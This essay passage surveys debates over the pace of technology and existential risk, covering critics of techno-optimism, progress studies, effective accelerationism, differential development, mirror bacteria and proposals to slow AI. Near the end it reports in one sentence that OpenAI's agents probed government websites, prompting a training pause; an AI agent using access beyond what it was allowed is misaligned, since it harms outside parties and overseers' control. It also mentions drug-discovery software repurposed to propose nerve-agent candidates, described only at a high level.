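The science journalist Adam Becker brought the charge to a wider audience in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He attacked Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence and space colonies, along with the existential-risk researchers whose ideas, in his view, support them. Becker thinks most of the world's greatest problems are social and require social solutions, so more technology or intelligence is unlikely to solve them. He also doubts that Mars could serve as a refuge. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were approaching, he would rather stay on Earth than move to a Mars base like the one Elon Musk wants to build. He thinks everyone on Earth would probably die, but everyone on Mars certainly would once supplies from Earth stopped.

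Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, reviewed the book with open contempt, together with Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity*. He answered that a colony would depend on supplies from Earth only at first, so the sooner people start one, the sooner it can survive alone. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Mars can never be a refuge, but it doesn't establish whether independence would take fifty years or five thousand.

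Ćirković also accused Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence a fantasy while wanting to regulate the companies that are trying to build it. According to Ćirković, witches would be dangerous if they existed, but nobody needs insurance against them. Becker can hold both views without contradiction, however, because people can do a lot of harm in pursuit of something impossible. Ćirković's own example shows this, since European courts executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft even though witches didn't exist.

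Ćirković's best argument is that social solutions are technology too. He cites the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who called technology "the active human interface with the material world". On that definition, Becker isn't against technology. Like most people who study existential risk, he wants more of one kind and less of another.

Ćirković denies that progress is inevitable. He says that none of the possible futures will follow with "metaphysical necessity", because the outcome depends on people's decisions and perhaps on chance. But he also claims that the only real alternatives are transhumanism and antihumanism, which regards humanity as a blight on the planet. He thinks a humanism that wants to keep people roughly as they are would turn into one of the two, because evolution will continue whatever we wish. Cremer and Kemp had complained about this kind of choice between a high-tech future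 and ruin, with nothing in between.

Becker admits that he doesn't know what should replace the dream of an immortal future in space. Ćirković treats this as proof of intellectual bankruptcy, but a person can see what is wrong with an idea without having a better one.

In Prospect in 2026, the science writer Philip Ball made a similar criticism of warnings about AI. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had just left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Journalists mostly assumed that people who build AI must know best. Ball replied that the industry has spent years telling a story in which brilliant men create machines nobody else can understand, and technical advance is practically a law of nature. A warning that AI will kill everyone fits that story because it too presents the technology as awesomely powerful. Ball accepts that AI does real harm, for instance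 by displacing workers and giving a few companies too much power, but he thinks the talk of extinction distracts people from regulating AI.

Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an expert on how societies respond to it. But the warnings are older than the industry he blames. Bostrom had no product to sell when he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the dangers in 2002, more than a decade before OpenAI existed. Coxon's complaint also makes little sense if AI is inevitable, because he blamed the companies for racing, which is fair only if they could slow down.

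## Since 2022: Proposals to speed up, slow down or steer technology

People in this dispute now make practical proposals about the pace of technology. Some want to speed up invention in general, and others want to stop particular projects. Between them are people who care less about the overall pace than about the order in which technologies arrive, and want protective ones to come before dangerous ones.

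### Progress studies

In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed a new field called "progress studies". Their definition of progress, which Cowen quotes in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019), covers the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They wanted to understand these advances so they could be sped up. They complained that the relevant knowledge is scattered. Someone who wants to find and train talented students, for example, would have to read psychologists, sociologists, economists and researchers who study athletes.

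Historians replied in The Conversation's *Can progress studies contribute to knowledge?* that they had been studying progress for generations, and warned that people have often used words like "successful" and "brilliant" to excuse colonial expropriation. Neither side was mainly concerned with catastrophe. Cowen and Collison defined progress by living standards, which can rise for a long time while the risk of catastrophe also rises.

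Jason Crawford, a former software engineer who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, has written most directly about safety. In his essay "Towards a philosophy of safety", which he introduces in The Roots of Progress' *What happened to the idea of progress?*, he calls the risks of future technologies "the best argument against a naive or heedless approach to progress". He treats safety as one dimension of progress, alongside speed, cost and power. He counts better clinical trials as an advance in medicine, even though trials make new medicines slower and more expensive to develop.

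Crawford rejects the safer-by-default assumption. He thinks people have to work for safety from both natural and technological hazards, and that halting progress isn't safe either. In his view, societies are too cautious about some things and too careless about others. Airport screening probably costs more than it is worth, while laboratories may be doing too little to stop pathogens escaping. One reason is that some deaths are easier to see than others. If travellers drive to avoid security queues, more of them die on the road, but people don't blame airport security for those deaths.

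Crawford also accepts much of what Bostrom said in 2002 about trial and error. Most safety improvements came after accidents, but he thinks people now have to anticipate dangers because their power to do damage has grown. He admits this is hard, since nobody guessed at first that X-rays, which people can't see or feel, might hurt them. He opposes a general slowdown but would allow narrow or temporary bans on research, for instance on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous.

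Treating safety as a dimension of progress leaves open how much it should count. Suppose a new technique in virology would save 5,000 lives a year but add a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, so the technique would do more harm than good. If the chance were one in ten million, it would do more good than harm. Crawford and the people who study existential risk could agree on every definition and still disagree about how large that chance is.

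Effective altruists and members of the progress movement agree on a lot. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (Collier and Crawford), Clara Collier observes that both want to know how people can steer technology. The article's subtitle expresses the hope that Marc Andreessen won't read it "and polarize everyone again".

### The strong belief returns

Andreessen is a venture capitalist who helped write one of the first popular web browsers. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that more technology can solve every material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". He wrote that a "mass demoralization campaign" had gone on for sixty years "against technology and against life". His list of names for this campaign begins with "existential risk" and includes "Precautionary Principle", "tech ethics" and "risk management".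 He promised to explain to people who hold such ideas that "their fears are unwarranted and the future is bright", but he didn't answer any of the arguments that Bostrom, Rees or Ord had given for those fears.

Andreessen cites solved problems as evidence. People invented the Green Revolution because they were starving, and vaccines because they suffered from pandemics. In each case, most people survived while inventors worked on the problem. Andreessen quotes Deutsch on the duty to be optimistic, but Deutsch was more careful, saying that people fail when they don't know enough "in time".

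Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Max More had made a milder version of this argument against Joy. Anyone who counts preventable deaths as a reason not to delay AI also has to count the deaths it causes as a reason not to rush, which Andreessen doesn't do.

He has a much better case on nuclear power, which he thinks excessive caution held back. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. If fear of reactors leads a country to generate 100 terawatt-hours a year from coal instead, about 2,500 more people die each year. But engineers would survive even the worst reactor accident and could study it. The example therefore shows that people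 can be far too cautious about a limited danger, but it provides little evidence about unlimited ones.

Andreessen ends with a list of "patron saints" of techno-optimism. It includes von Neumann, who asked whether humanity could survive technology, and Russell, who warned that hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, makes a stronger claim than Andreessen does. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's launch to a May 2022 post by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argued in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing this. Like Kant, they attribute a plan to nature,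 but they base theirs on thermodynamics. They want to follow the "will of the universe" and describe their movement as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

A commenter on the post asked what we would think of a doctor who refused to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wanted her nutrients back. The comparison is fair, because a physical tendency doesn't show that the outcome is good. It doesn't show that civilization will grow either, since a forest fire also turns stored energy into entropy, and does it much faster than the forest would have.

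Jezos and bayeslord also say there is "no need to worry" about "zombie" intelligences that aren't conscious, because conscious ones would outcompete them. Bostrom had questioned this in 2004 when he imagined the Mindless Outsourcers, and Jezos and bayeslord give no evidence that consciousness is an advantage. They add that they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". If machines replaced humanity and went on expanding, they could count that as a success, so they and Rees are not trying to protect the same thing.

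The most serious argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is that regulators make mistakes because they have simple models of a complicated society, and that by suppressing variety they leave society less able to adapt. Jezos and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness within it. That is a good reason to let many companies try different things. But selection improves a population by eliminating the failures, so it can't protect humanity from a failure that would eliminate everyone.

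### Effort or trend

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. In its strong form, the good will certainly prevail by a long way, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. In its weak form, the good may prevail by a small margin, and technology is one important cause among several. A defender of either form has to say what the facts are or will be, which values matter, why the good outweighs the bad by those values, and what technology contributes.

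Danaher thinks the strong form fails because nobody knows enough about the future. He cites Michael Keary's criticism of climate models that assume smooth technical improvement, when invention has been uneven and often dependent on luck. He defends a modest optimism based on what people can do together. On this view a good future is possible, and it depends partly on people choosing good goals and building institutions to pursue them. Believing that they can succeed makes them more likely to try.

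Crawford fits this description well. Andreessen moves between the two kinds of optimism. He quotes Deutsch's remark that the future is open, but he also writes that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and invention "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". Only a forecast like that could make fear of extinction look unreasonable in advance. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on effort has good reason to ask what could go wrong.

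Danaher's claim that optimism helps bring about the outcomes it expects rests on studies of individuals. Patients with HIV or breast cancer who felt they had some control tended to do better, and so did couples who idealized each other. These findings don't transfer easily to dangerous technology, because an engineer who is too hopeful may skip a test that would have protected other people, whereas a patient mainly risks her own health. Danaher partly allows for this, because he wants people to be confident that they can build institutions, not to assume that things will turn out well.

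Danaher's definition also doesn't measure safety, because the good could prevail over the bad by a wide margin on the day before a catastrophe. He recognizes that someone can think the present is wonderful and still fear for the future, and he notes that existential threats make many optimists conservative.

### Choosing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. He thought that even if people will eventually build everything they can, they may be able to influence which things they build first. In biology, that meant speeding up the development of vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and delaying the spread of biological weapons.

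Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into advice for governments and research funders in their 2022 paper *Differential Technology Development*. They distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- **Safety technologies** make a particular technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor.
- **Defensive technologies** protect people from a technology that somebody else is using, as a vaccine protects them from a biological weapon.
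- **Substitutes** provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does for coal.

Defence doesn't reliably come first without such help. McAleese points out that physicists built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but still can't generate electricity from controlled fusion. Making a reaction run away was easier than keeping it under control.

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the idea a more popular form in *My techno-optimism*, an essay published a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that delaying technology usually costs more than people realize, but he thought AI was different because it might become more capable than humans. He proposed "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. He wanted faster progress on clean indoor air, disease monitoring, secure software and tools that help people check what they are told.

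Buterin's political argument against Bostrom's case for surveillance is that people need a powerful authority to protect them when attack is easier than defence, but small communities can protect themselves when defence is easier. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped it remain independent without a large empire's army. If everyone had cheap protection from engineered viruses, governments would have less reason to watch every biologist.

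In January 2025 Buterin considered what to do if defensive technology wasn't enough. He suggested making companies and users legally liable for the harm AI does and, as a stronger measure, building a switch into advanced chips so that they would need fresh signatures from international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could make exceptions. In an emergency, the world could cut its computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The proposal is surprisingly centralized for someone who likes decentralization, and it suggests that he didn't expect defensive technology to be enough against AI.

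### Vaccines against designed viruses

Suppose tools for designing a deadly virus will be widely available in ten years, and a system that can deliver a vaccine within 100 days will be ready in fifteen. If the chance of a devastating attack during the gap is 2 per cent a year, the total risk over those five years is about 10 per cent. Doubling the speed of all research would only halve the gap, as in Tabarrok's example, but delaying the design tools by two years and bringing the vaccine system forward by three would close it.

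The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine research, adopted the 100-day figure as a target after COVID-19. Researchers would prepare by making and testing a prototype vaccine for each of the roughly 25 families of virus that infect people. When a new virus appeared, they would only have to adapt the prototype for its family.

How much this helps depends on how fast the virus spreads. If 100 people are infected at first and the number doubles every ten days, about 100,000 people will have caught the virus by day 100. By day 300 the same calculation gives more than 100 billion, so the virus would have run out of people to infect long before then. If masks and cleaner air slow the doubling time to twenty days, about 3,200 people will have been infected by day 100 and 3.3 million by day 300. So a fast vaccine and slow spread together help much more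 than a moderate improvement in either.

Unlike nature, an attacker can study vaccines and design a virus to escape them. Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and good masks are harder to evade because they work in much the same way whatever the virus's genes are. This is a reason to spend more on them than experience with natural pandemics would justify.

### Can anyone tell which technologies are protective?

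Critics of differential development say that nobody can reliably sort technologies in advance, and some examples support them. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with their AI software for finding new medicines, which normally protected patients by penalizing molecules that were predicted to be poisonous. When they changed one setting to reward predicted toxicity instead, the software used the same predictions to propose 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules.

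Vaccine research has a similar problem. Some vaccines use a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into the body, and researchers want to stop the immune system from attacking the carrier. What they learn could help someone make a dangerous virus that evades immunity. Sandbrink and Gregory Koblentz have argued that messenger-RNA vaccines carry less of this risk because they don't need a carrier virus. Funders can therefore favour one way of making vaccines over another, which is often easier than judging vaccines as a whole.

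The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) sets a much higher standard, counting a change as progress only if people "systematically identify and internalize its externalities as far as reasonably possible", which means finding the harm it does to others and dealing with it beforehand. One of its examples is leaded petrol. Thomas Midgley found in 1921 that lead stopped engines from knocking, and the last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so in 2021. A lack of foresight doesn't explain this, because the companies carried on after refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924.

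The Consilience Project's main example is artificial fertilizer, which pollutes rivers and also feeds around half the world's population. Nobody could have predicted either effect with any accuracy before the First World War. A strict rule against unknown side effects would have stopped fertilizer from being used, and it is hard to believe that the world would have been better off. Differential development requires less foresight, since a funder only has to judge correctly more often than chance and can change course later.

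### What if a rival carries on?

Von Neumann doubted that anyone could suppress a technology for long, and competition is the main reason to agree with him. If nine out of ten laboratories stop and the tenth is two years behind, their pause delays the technology by only two years.

Those two years could still be valuable if people use them to prepare. Differential development also means speeding up defences as well as delaying dangerous technologies. Delay requires the agreement of everyone who might build the technology, but a rich foundation can speed up work on air filters by itself. Competition therefore weakens the case for delay but barely affects the case for funding defences.

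Scientists have sometimes worked together to delay dangerous research. In 1974, genetic engineering researchers voluntarily stopped certain experiments for about eight months, until they could agree on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. Few laboratories were involved, and the pause had a definite purpose and end. Later, most scientists accepted that nobody should yet edit the genes of human embryos for pregnancy, but He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done it, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment on a large scale, so the rule survived, but even one violation would be unacceptable for a technology that could kill everyone.

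### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. No such organism exists, and the scientists thought that making one would take at least ten years and a lot of money.

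Scientists feared that the body would hardly detect a mirror bacterium. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules, and a mirror-image molecule would often fail to fit, much as a right hand fails to fit a left glove. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the fragments, which helps the body produce antibodies, but their enzymes can't easily break down mirror proteins. People, animals and plants all depend on such defences, so a mirror bacterium might cause lethal infections in many species at once. In soil and water, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

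One reason to doubt the prediction is that most of the sugars and amino acids in nature would be the wrong way round for a mirror bacterium to eat. The scientists replied that it could live on nutrients such as glycerol, which have no left- or right-handed form, and that engineers could help it use others. Another reason is that some immune defences, such as corrosive chemicals, would still work against it. Nobody can test the whole prediction safely, because that would require making the organism.

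The group included two Nobel laureates and biologists who had been trying to build synthetic cells. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to create them unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

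The proposal not to create mirror cells is close to the relinquishment Joy had asked for, but it is specific about what to give up. The lost benefits would be small. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because enzymes break them down slowly, but chemists can make many of them without a living cell. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing half of humanity amounts to 400,000 expected deaths.

Since then, donors have funded a new organization, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and scientists discussed the danger at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The same year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. Researchers now disagree mostly about how early to stop. Some would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins, because having one would remove one of the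 largest obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Others want the ribosome because it could produce mirror-image drugs cheaply. In 2022, Ting Zhu's laboratory in China had used a mirror-image enzyme to make some of the RNA that a mirror ribosome would need.

The warning shows that scientists can identify a possible black ball from Bostrom's urn before anyone draws it, and that some will abandon their own research as a result. They have not yet shown that they can hold the technology back. Nobody could have made a mirror bacterium in 2024, so they have given up very little by stopping. Restraint will be harder to maintain if the work becomes cheap enough for a small laboratory that disagrees with the others.

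### Pacing AI

Companies and governments have much more to lose by slowing AI. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none of the leading laboratories did. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July. McAleese also mentions the problem of a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving during a pause and developers may advance very suddenly when it ends. Buterin's switch would limit this, because it would restrict the chips themselves.

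In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". But evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, and the other two steps require rivals to cooperate. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

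Mark Zuckerberg suggested that companies didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors.

Zuckerberg was right that a company can stop by itself, at least for a while. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models that month after its agents probed government websites. OpenAI was responding to a failure that people had noticed and survived, but Amodei was asking companies to slow down before a worse one, and to trust one another to do it.

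Trump's refusal doesn't come from a general faith in science. In May 2025 he had ordered a pause in federal funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. No large industry was making money from such research, and he believed it had caused COVID-19.
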